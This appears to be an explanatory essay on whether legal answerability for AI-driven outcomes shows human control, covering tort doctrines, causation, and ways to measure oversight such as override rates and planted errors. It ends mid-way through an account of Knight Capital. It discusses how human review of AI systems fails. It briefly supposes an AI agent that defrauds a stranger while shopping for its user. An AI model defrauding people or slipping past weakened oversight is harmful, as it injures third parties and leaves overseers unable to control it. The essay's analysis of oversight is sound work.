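# Does legal answerability show who controls AI-driven outcomes?

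## What does "answerable" mean in law, and why is it taken as a sign of control?

A person or organisation is legally answerable for an outcome if the law can make them explain it or pay for it, or can punish them for it. They have causal control over the outcome if they can change it by choosing differently, and have enough knowledge and time to do so. The same person or organisation often has both. For example, a driver who runs a red light and causes a crash could have braked, and a court will make that driver pay for the crash.

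Artificial intelligence (AI) loosens the connection. A company can leave a computer system to approve loans, trade shares or change prices without anyone choosing each result. When one of those results does harm there is usually still somebody to sue, and it is easy to treat this as proof that a human being remains in charge. The inference has three steps:

1. For every outcome that an AI system brings about, some person or company is liable.
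2. Whoever is liable for an outcome has control over it.
3. So people are in control of what AI systems do.

The claim that someone is always liable has respectable support. An AI system cannot be a defendant. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares its position in American law with that of an animal, which is property, so the victim of a dog bite sues the owner. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on unintended harms caused by AI systems. The Taskforce found that existing private law can largely deal with these harms, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A business, for example, cannot escape responsibility for false information merely because a chatbot produced it. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability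 clarified* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms.

The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, had been more worried a year earlier. Its *AI and the Law* (2025) points out that many firms may help build and apply one system, which makes it harder to settle who is responsible for its output. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Commission's warning of cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable". On this evidence, somebody is liable for most AI-driven harms in England, but probably not for all of them.

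The inference therefore depends on the claim that liability brings control with it, and the Taskforce's own work makes that claim harder to defend. Its draft statement defined AI as autonomous technology. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the drafters meant that the relation between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited ability to control the output. The Taskforce thus treated weak control as a defining feature of AI, even though it thought English law could mostly identify a liable party.

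### The IBM slide

The best-known statement linking accountability to decision-making comes from a page that people attribute to a 1979 IBM training session. According to the page, a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

The attribution is plausible but unconfirmed. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter post from February 2017. The poster said that it came from internal training in 1979, and later that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". Since the archivist could not find the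 original, that credit may well be based on the same image.

The page states a rule that only those who can answer for a decision should make it. Even if every firm obeyed the rule, someone could still be answerable for a decision without making it, and firms do not have to obey it. A bank can name a senior manager who answers for its lending software and still let the software make the lending decisions.

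### The legal routes

A person or company can become answerable in several ways, most of them under tort law. Tort law lets an injured person claim damages for a wrong without relying on a contract.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone and causes a fatal collision. The claimant must prove that the motorist owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises.

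Strict liability does not depend on fault. A demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall may have to pay even if it took every precaution, because blasting is abnormally dangerous. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, wants courts to treat AI the same way because its creators have acknowledged that they do not know what it is capable of. Her argument for making developers pay therefore starts from their lack of knowledge, and so from their lack of control.

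Product liability is a common form of strict liability. A shop that sells a toaster with faulty wiring is liable for the resulting kitchen fire even if it handled the toaster with care. One justification the Congressional Research Service lists is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can. This justification would apply equally if the seller could not have found the fault.

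Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. The UNC School of Government's *Accidents Happen, But Who's Responsible* illustrates it with a garden centre that is answerable to a customer for an employee's negligence.

Contract law works differently because the parties choose their own duties. A caterer who fails to deliver a promised wedding dinner owes damages, and in English and American law a broken-down van is generally no excuse. German law is more lenient toward a party that was not at fault. As a result, Waltermann (2021) writes in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, when software makes or performs a contract on its own, the other party bears the loss if the operator can show that they violated no obligation themselves.

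Regulators can also impose fines, as when an inspector finds rats in a restaurant kitchen. Many regulatory rules require only proof of the breach, while others excuse a business that took all reasonable precautions. But to convict someone of a crime, for example assault for punching a stranger, a prosecutor must usually prove both the wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness.

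The table simplifies English and American law to bring out what each route requires by way of control.

| Route | Must anyone prove control? | Control over what? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | In part: a careless act or omission that made a difference, and a foreseeable harm | The defendant's own conduct |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | No | None required, beyond carrying on the activity |
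| Vicarious liability | In part: authority over the worker | The working relationship, whoever chose the particular act |
| Product liability | No: a defect at the time of sale that caused the injury is enough | None required, beyond selling the product |
| Contract | Generally no, though fault counts for more in German law | None required, beyond making the promise |
| Regulatory fine | Depends on the rule, often no | The regulated business, and sometimes its precautions |
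| Criminal guilt | Usually yes: a wrongful act and a guilty mind | The accused person's own act |

The inference from liability to control has some basis. Waltermann observes that existing rules often require some control and foreseeability, or some wrongful conduct, before a person or company is liable. But she also argues that legal responsibility is a social construct, which lawmakers can attach to whatever they choose. If she is right, liability does not by definition imply control. It is at best a rough sign of control, and how reliable it is depends on the route to liability.

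Negligence comes closest of the civil routes to testing for control, but even it concerns conduct that may have happened long before the harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of advanced AI models, and insists that courts should consider whether the developer was careless in releasing a model, not whether the model itself behaved "negligently". A verdict against the developer on those terms is good evidence that it could have acted differently before release, but no evidence that anyone could have changed what the model did six months later.

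### But-for cause, proximate cause and foreseeability

Most of these routes require a causal link between defendant and harm, and this requirement is where answerability comes closest to causal control. Courts in the English-speaking world generally divide causation into two questions, one of which is factual. Under the but-for test, the factual question is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the motorist's victim had died of a heart attack a second before the impact, the motorist did not cause the death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test appeals to people because it isolates something they care about, which is whether the defendant made a difference to how the world went.

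However, too many things make a difference. The crash would also not have happened if the motorist's parents had never met. Courts therefore also require the cause to be proximate, meaning that it was connected to the harm directly enough to justify liability as a matter of public policy. The usual limit is foreseeability, so defendants answer for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated but not for remote or freakish ones. Proximate cause has no precise definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the stock formulas (the cause must be direct, the harm must be foreseeable, the connection must not be a coincidence) and notes that lawyers often use them as synonyms, although the decided cases show that they are not.

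A defendant whose conduct meets the but-for test had at least one ingredient of causal control, since a different choice would have led to a different outcome. The test does not establish the other ingredients, knowledge and time. Foreseeability normally concerns the kind of harm a reasonable person would expect. A firm may foresee that its software will someday overcharge a customer but be unable to know which customer or when.

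The legal test and control also diverge in cases that don't involve computers. If two people each carelessly start a fire, and either fire alone would have burned down a house, courts hold both liable, even though neither person could have saved the house by being careful. A passer-by who watches a stranger drown within arm's reach could have changed the outcome, but in most of the English-speaking world has no legal duty to help unless a special relationship, an earlier undertaking or a part in causing the danger created one.

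When a second person deliberately steps in and does the harm, the first person is often not liable, because the second has broken the causal chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's conditions for this include that the second person acted with great culpability and is a responsible agent. On the usual legal view, an AI system is neither culpable nor responsible. Its choices should therefore not break the chain as a human criminal's would, however independently it made them, and a claim can still reach the company behind it. The company may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But the claim reaches the company easily because of the machine's legal status, which tells us little about who controlled the outcome.

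Lawyers also disagree about whether proximate cause is a fact. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes an old dispute between formalists and legal realists. Formalists think proximate cause is cause in the ordinary sense, which a court can find by investigating what happened. Legal realists think it is a disguised judgment about who ought to be responsible. If the realists are right, inferring control from liability is close to circular, because the court decides who should answer and calls that party the cause, and an observer then reads the word "cause" as a finding about control.

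### Three kinds of control

"Control" is ambiguous too. Suppose a chain of hardware shops starts using a pricing program on a Friday. The managers let it set the price of any item between $50 and $2,000 and publish the new price immediately. On Saturday night the state declares a storm emergency, during which state law forbids steep price rises. The program then raises the price of a generator from $400 to $1,900, and the website sells sixty before anyone opens the sales report on Monday. The regulator fines the company.

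The company had control over deployment, the power to decide whether to use a system, for what, and with which permissions. Its managers could have left the program off, kept generators out of it or set a lower ceiling. Nobody had control over the act, the power to determine or veto a particular decision. The managers could have kept a veto by requiring approval for any rise above 20%, but they gave it up for speed. The power to stop is the ability to notice that a system is doing harm and halt it before the harm is complete. The program had an off switch, but it was no use over the weekend because nobody was watching.

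If a manager had instead typed in $1,900 by hand, the regulator could have imposed the same fine. An outsider who knows only that the company paid the fine therefore cannot tell whether a person chose the price.

The managers arguably controlled the price indirectly, by choosing a program that might set it. That may well be enough to blame them. How much control it gave them depends on how tightly their choice constrained the price. A ceiling of $450 would have constrained it tightly. With a ceiling of $2,000, they could have prevented the bad price mainly by not using the program, or by giving up most of what they wanted it for.

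### Masters and employers

Long before computers, the law could make people liable for acts they had not directed. A Roman slave had no legal personality but could run a business with a *peculium*, a fund the master gave the slave to manage. Mukherjee and Chang describe two of the claims open to someone who had dealt with the slave. The *actio quod iussu* made the master liable in full for deals he had directly ordered, while the *actio de peculio* made him liable, up to the fund's value, for deals the slave made in running the fund. Under the second claim, a master could have to pay for deals he had neither ordered nor heard of, though he had controlled whether to grant the fund and how large to make it.

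The parallel between Roman slaves and AI extends only to how liability was arranged, since slaves were human beings with wills of their own. Roman law supports the inference from liability to control better than it first appears to, because it matched a master's liability to what he had authorised. Someone could therefore infer a good deal about what the master had decided from knowing which claim had succeeded, but not from knowing only that he had paid.

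Modern employers are similarly liable under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the superior answer"). According to EBSCO's *Vicarious liability*, they are liable for what employees do wrong in the course of their work, whether or not they authorised the particular act. The claim rests on the employment relationship, and the UNC School of Government contrasts it with liability for the employer's own wrongdoing. Control is still relevant, because LegalMatch's *Respondeat Superior* lists the employer's authority to control the employee among the things a claimant must establish. Employers do have this authority, since they can train, discipline and dismiss, but it is authority over a person's work in general. If a garden-centre worker leaves a hose across a path and a customer trips, the owner is liable even if she was at lunch and had repeatedly told the staff to coil the hoses.

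The outer limit of the doctrine does not follow control either. An employer is ordinarily not liable for an employee's independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's. Ramakrishnan applies this to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. In his example, a user sends the agent to buy party supplies, and along the way it starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. Ramakrishnan thinks that treating this fraud as part of the agent's employment would badly strain the doctrine. Liability would be much more plausible if the agent had cheated the seller of the supplies. Yet the user might have been no more able to prevent that fraud than the first.

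### Four combinations and the responsibility gap

Since answerability and control can vary separately, a person or organisation may stand in any of four relations to an outcome:

- answerable and in control;
- answerable without control;
- in control without being answerable;
- neither answerable nor in control.

When a court awards damages against a company, it rules out the last two possibilities for that company and leaves the first two open. Showing that the company had control requires separate evidence of what it could have known and done, and when.

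This problem is easy to confuse with a better-known one described by Matthias (2004) in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that learning machines create harms for which nobody can justly be responsible, because responsibility requires control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, he wrote, the operating manual transfers control from maker to user by specifying what the machine will do. The user answers for the consequences if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer answers for them if it does not. This division breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that neither party supplied or could predict.

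One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses a meeting and a large sum is lost. The manufacturer can say that the system had changed its own settings since installation. It may be possible to prove mathematically that the system will approach the best average waiting time, but it learns by trial and error, so it has to make errors along the way. He concluded that the manufacturer could not justly be held answerable for this failure.

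Matthias argued that people cannot be responsible for what they do not control. Inferring control from legal answerability relies on the same principle, since it assumes that whoever is responsible must have had control. The principle is most convincing as a claim about justice. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but the principle is too strong as a description of the law, because product liability, vicarious liability and much of contract law can make a company pay without proof that it controlled the event. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of fault, but the question of who had control arises even when someone plainly meets those conditions or the law does not require them.

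Matthias came close to this in a footnote, where he allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning of their dangers in the manual, but he set that aside as "a different point". If a court ordered the manufacturer to compensate the executive's firm on that ground, the gap would be closed in law, but the manufacturer would still have no way of knowing which floor the elevator would fail to serve the next morning.

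## How can control over an outcome be measured without asking who is liable?

An observer can look for each part of causal control (the choice, the knowledge and the time) without knowing who would be held liable. Economists, computer scientists, philosophers and engineers have developed tools that help, though most of them were working on other problems.

Suppose an airline uses software that reads each refund claim and recommends paying or refusing it. A supervisor must sign every recommendation before it takes effect and may reverse any of them, so she formally decides every claim. She handles 10,000 claims a month, which leaves her a little under a minute for each.

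### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, provide terms for describing the supervisor's position. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among several projects. The projects look alike to anyone who has not studied them, and at least one would be a disaster.

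The boss has probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss learns this, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If only the subordinate does, she approves his proposal without checking it, because choosing blindly herself might lead to a disastrous project, while his favourite will probably benefit her somewhat. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

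Suppose that the airline's supervisor studies 5% of claims closely enough to form her own view, so E = 0.05, and that the software has the facts it needs in 95% of them, so e = 0.95. If the two are independent, the 10,000 claims divide as follows:

- the supervisor decides 5%, or 500 claims;
- the software decides 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, which is 9,025 claims;
- neither is informed in 0.05 × 0.95, or about 5%, which is 475 claims.

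In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed subordinate admits it and recommends doing nothing. Refund software may well produce a recommendation even when it lacks the relevant information. If it does, the supervisor signs 475 recommendations that aren't based on anyone's knowledge of the individual cases.

An informed boss gets her best result, worth B. An uninformed one can expect only αeB, where α is the share of B that the subordinate's favourite project is worth to her on average and e is the probability that the subordinate is informed. Her gain from becoming informed is the difference, (1 − αe)B, and she studies projects only until the extra effort outweighs the extra benefit. If α = 0.9, the gain is 0.55B when the subordinate is informed half the time, but only 0.145B, about a quarter as much, when the subordinate is informed 95% of the time. A sensible supervisor, not just a lazy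 one, will therefore check less as the software improves, and she will lose real authority even if her job description never changes.

Aghion and Tirole found that a boss with too many subordinates has less time to learn about each one's work, and that a boss who loses money by waiting investigates briefly or not at all. Overload and urgency are both common where a company has bought software to make many decisions quickly.

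The same person can have real authority over some cases and only formal authority over others. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because an automated process produced a low score. Averaging the manager's control across all the candidates would hide this difference.

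Knowledge without formal authority gives no control either. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions.

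This tool's main weakness is that E is hard to observe. The supervisor's signature looks the same whether or not she has studied the claim. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, checking whom the decisions benefit, counting how often the boss overrules people, and finding out whose favour everyone in the organisation seeks. They also suggest inferring real authority from how courts assess it, but that doesn't help test whether legal outcomes reflect control.

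The model also treats knowledge as all or nothing, and it takes the list of possible projects as given. The calculation leaves out the airline's directors, who chose the software and wrote the refund rules, even though they may have more influence over the 9,025 claims than anyone who handles them.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close a party came to making the difference. They start from a problem with the but-for test. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, the votes plainly caused the victory, but no single vote made a difference because the candidate would have won without it.

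They measure a party's responsibility for an outcome by counting the other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. If the smallest number of such changes is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch reversed the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six voters in the majority could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0, since they did not cause the victory.

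A party scores above zero only if it was an "actual cause", a term from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, which first appeared in 2001. Their definition has three conditions. First, the event and the outcome must both have happened. Second, the outcome must depend on the event in some circumstances, possibly imaginary, as it would in the election if five other people had voted differently. Third, the cause must include nothing superfluous. If Suzy sneezes while throwing a rock that breaks a bottle, the sneeze is not part of the cause.

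A further clause limits when imaginary circumstances can be used to show that an event was a cause. Suppose Billy also throws a rock with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle if Suzy had stayed at home. It still isn't a cause, because the definition also requires the result to occur when the intermediate steps are reset to what actually happened, and Billy's rock actually hit nothing. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives a stricter version. Any event that passes the but-for test is a cause under every version.

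At the airline, a wrong refusal requires both a bad recommendation from the software and a supervisor's signature. Changing either would have prevented the refusal, so each scores 1. Suppose instead that the airline refuses a claim if any of three fraud checks flags it, and all three flagged this one. Changing one check's result would have prevented the refusal only if the other two had passed the claim, so each scores 1/3. Adding more checks of this kind would reduce the influence of each existing one.

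The supervisor has a score of 1, despite the finding that she really decides only 5% of claims, because the score is calculated as if she had full knowledge of the facts. It reflects how critical her signature was but doesn't account for whether she could have known that this was the claim to stop.

Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what they knew beforehand. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

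If the supervisor knows that 2% of recommendations are wrong but cannot tell which, her degree of blame for signing a wrong one is 0.02. If she had read a note on the file saying that the airline itself cancelled the flight, her degree of blame would be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern point out that one can also calculate blame from what a person should have known. That figure is often more relevant in court, but it depends on a judgment about what to expect of people, which a measure of control should leave out.

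The formula has other limits, several of which its inventors acknowledge. A lone voter who decides an election 1–0 scores 1, and so does each member of the majority in a 100–99 vote, although that member shared the decision with ninety-nine other people. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch gives way at just under 1,000, the two score the same. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) adds a case in which one person holds 1,000 votes and another holds one. If the person with 1,000 votes is allowed to split them, the person with one vote still scores 1/2, because an even split would make the single vote decisive.

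The score can also depend on how the analyst draws the causal diagram. Suzy's throw scores 1/2 in a simple diagram that shows only who threw and whether the bottle broke, and 1 in a more detailed one that shows whose rock hit the bottle. A company could lower its score by describing the same events in less detail.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that 1/(k + 1) applies only to a known set of past actions with a known result, whereas a designer wants to know how much influence the human will have, on average, over future events. They instead use information theory to measure the human's share, which is roughly the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the outcome that remains once an observer knows everything the automated part of the system did. This share is 0 if the software fully determines the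 outcome and 1 if the software has no bearing on it.

If half of the airline's recommendations are refusals, and the supervisor reverses 20 of the 10,000 in a pattern the software's data would not predict, her share is about 2%. Douer and Meyer applied the model to weapon systems and found that the human share was often low even where people kept major functions. They concluded that policies of keeping "humans in the loop" are misleading.

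The model assumes that the system's behaviour is stable and that the analyst knows how both the human and the machine perform. It also does not account for time. A follow-up, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), adds measures for past events, including two for a single interaction, the kind an accident investigator would usually need.

### Tracking and tracing

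A person can have great influence over a system without approving its individual decisions, for instance by designing it well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to say when this amounts to control. They wrote with autonomous weapons in mind, but meant the account to cover other systems, such as self-driving cars. A system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions:

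- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may rightly hold its effects against them.

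Tracking requires more than correct answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so using the background. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so it would have classified a husky standing in snow as a wolf.

A tester can look for the same fault in the refund software by changing one fact at a time. Suppose she edits 100 refused claims so that the airline, not the passenger, cancelled the flight. Every recommendation should switch to a refund, but only 60 do, so the software misses a reason that matters to the airline in 40% of cases. She then corrects the passenger's spelling in another 100 claims, which should make no difference, but the recommendation changes in 15 of them. No system will score perfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the reliability required depends on the purpose.

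Tracing has a simpler score, the number of people who meet both halves of the condition. Suppose that an engineer at the software company knows that the program often misreads scanned medical certificates, but assumes that the airline checks them. The supervisor accepts responsibility for the refusals, but has never heard that the program misreads certificates. Each meets only half of the condition, so the score is zero. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military example in which programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

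Naming someone as responsible does not raise the score for control. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. He writes that arbitrarily naming the safety driver or a software engineer as the responsible person would not satisfy tracing. That person would need suitable training and a system that made it technically feasible to act on the responsibility.

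Tracking and real authority can lead to opposite conclusions about who has control. If the software's recommendations match the airline's reasons perfectly, it passes the tracking test even though the supervisor reads almost nothing. On Aghion and Tirole's account, the software still has the real authority. The airline's control depends largely on how quickly the recommendations can be changed when its reasons change. Suppose the airline decides to be generous to passengers stranded by a storm. If somebody can rewrite the rules and the recommendations change that afternoon, the airline has a great deal of control, whatever the supervisor does. If the software company needs three months to retrain the program, the airline has very little control until then, and its satisfaction with earlier results was not evidence that it could control new ones.

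The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, the designer's, a legislator's or somebody else's, so a system can be under human control without being under the control of the person who signs. The reasons do not have to be good either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a weapon is under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack and it does what the commander wants.

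People also have both immediate and wider reasons for an act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates immediate intentions, such as sending a particular draft, from the wider aims behind them, and argues that a system can follow the intention perfectly and still fail the aim. An AI agent told to book the cheapest flight, for example, might choose one that lands an hour after the user's meeting has ended. A tester who checked only whether the agent followed instructions would miss this failure.

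Kozlovski's main criticism is that reasons do not always favour one option. For example, a passenger with a non-refundable ticket misses a flight because her child is ill. Kindness favours a refund, but fairness to other passengers favours a refusal. Both answers are defensible, so a tester has no single correct answer to compare with the software's. He also notes that the tracing condition is deliberately vague about what it means to understand a system. It might require only knowing how the system usually behaves, or it might require expert knowledge of its internal workings, which hardly any supervisor has.

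Researchers have begun to collect data on the two conditions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes interviews based on these conditions with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, and proposes similar interviews for teams whose AI agents prepare changes to live software. One question is when people believe human approval is required. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measurements of how drivers and partly automated cars behave together. Using both makes sense because people's sense of their own contribution may differ from their actual contribution, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) points out.

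### Overrides, planted errors and the clock

An organisation can also measure control from its own records. Suppose that 200 of the airline's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and the supervisor catches and reverses 20 of them. She has caught 10% of the errors. The other 180 go through, so her work lowers the error rate from 2% to 1.8% and changes 0.2% of outcomes.

The override rate, the share of recommendations she reverses, is also 0.2%. It is the easiest figure to collect, but it alone can't show how much control she has, because the system may be right. The table compares the supervisor with two others who reverse the same number of recommendations.

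| Supervisor | Wrong recommendations | Reversals | Errors caught | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded, with mediocre software | 200 | 20 | 20 (10%) | 180 |
| Careful, with excellent software | 20 | 20 | 20 (100%) | 0 |
| Reversing claims at random | 200 | 20 | 0.4 on average (0.2%) | About 219 |

If the supervisor never reverses a correct recommendation, the override rate equals the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors caught. A low override rate can therefore come from an accurate machine or from poor review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. This is right over 10,000 claims, but at an error rate of 2%, a set of twenty claims has a two-in-three chance of containing no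 errors to catch.

Strong control can itself lead to low override rates. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates censor themselves when they know a proposal will fail, so counting how often the boss overrules them understates the boss's influence. Similarly, if the software company retrained its program on the supervisor's past reversals, she would have fewer errors to reverse because her judgment had already shaped the recommendations.

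A high override rate doesn't prove control either. According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and an auditor should read individual cases alongside the figures. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) goes further, treating a system that needs frequent human intervention as badly designed and one that should not be in use. The ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to log the reasons for each override, which would at least distinguish supervisors who override carefully from those who do so at random.

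To work out the share of errors caught, an organisation has to know how many errors there were, and usually it does not. The airline needs the supervisor because it does not know which 200 recommendations are wrong. One solution is for the airline to add 50 claims with deliberately wrong recommendations to the supervisor's queue, count how many she stops, and cancel the rest before they reach a passenger. If she stops five, the estimate is that she catches 10% of errors. With only 50 planted errors, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, so the airline would have to repeat the exercise before relying on small differences.

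The result also gives a rough estimate of Aghion and Tirole's E for the claims where it matters most. A supervisor who studied a random 5% of claims would catch about 5% of the errors, so one who studies 5% and catches 10% is probably better than chance at choosing which claims to study.

The EDPS checklist includes running exercises of this kind and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends testing whether reviewers can do the task unaided, and having them write down their own judgment before they see the machine's. The airline could then compare the two sets of judgments to see how often the supervisor changes her mind to agree with the software.

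Planted errors may not resemble real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness. Litvak did not count false alarms, and he notes that nobody knows how his mix of errors compares with the mix in real papers. The same cautions apply to human reviewers, who may also become more alert if they learn they are being tested.

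A low catch rate can have different causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Suppose 100 of the airline's 200 errors are visible on the supervisor's screen, and she recognises 40 of those and can correct 20 before the refusal goes out. The catch rate is still 10%. Training her to recognise all 100 visible errors would raise it only to 25%, if she could still correct half of them in time. The remaining errors would either never appear on her screen or be too late to fix.

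A person's control over what an AI agent does depends heavily on when they review its work. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's outputs does not reliably catch its errors either, so people need to supervise it while it works.

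*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. This is evidence that people had frequent opportunities for control, but it doesn't show how many errors they caught. The paper also reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A system's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human attention it needs.

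The power to stop a system can be measured by how long it takes to notice the harm and, separately, how long it takes to halt the system. For example, the hardware chain's pricing program sold sixty overpriced generators over a weekend, or one every 36 minutes if the sales were spread evenly over 36 hours. If an alarm had reached a manager after an hour, and switching the program off had taken another twelve minutes, the program would have sold only two.

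Stopping work can also cause losses. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who lets a subordinate start work without approval and can halt it later at a loss. She will intervene only when letting the work continue would cause a larger loss than halting it, so she allows smaller harms even when she notices them. And if a single action does all the harm, as when a program deletes the only copy of an archive, nobody can react quickly enough to prevent it. Control then requires a veto beforehand or limits on what the program can reach.

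### Questions to ask about any case

These questions combine the four tools, and they apply to outcomes with or without AI.

1. Who decided to use the system for this task, and how tightly did the limits they set constrain what it could do?
2. Whose different choice would have changed this outcome, and how many other people or systems would also have had to act differently?
3. What did that person know about this particular case at the time, and how long did they have to find out more?
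4. If the people in charge changed their minds about what they wanted, how soon would the system's behaviour change?
5. Is there one person who understands what the system can do and also regards its effects as their own concern?
6. When someone plants errors, what share do the reviewers catch, and how many correct decisions do they reverse by mistake?
7. How long does it take someone to notice that the system is doing harm and to stop it, and how much of the harm is by then beyond repair?

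## When algorithms trade, do the firms and people who answer also decide?

Trading algorithms buy and sell faster than anyone could approve each order. Brokers and exchanges record those orders in detail, so investigators can often work out who could have prevented a bad run of trades and how long they had to do it. In three real events, answerability did not match control, in a different way each time. In a fourth case, a simulated market, learning programs came to trade somewhat like a cartel, and it is doubtful that anyone would have to answer for it.

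### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made a software error that cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the error. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg, but a technician left out one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written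 procedure required a check.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started running Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept placing trades for customer orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

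The firm had an earlier chance to prevent this. From 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the fault cost anything, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so they did not know about the fault.

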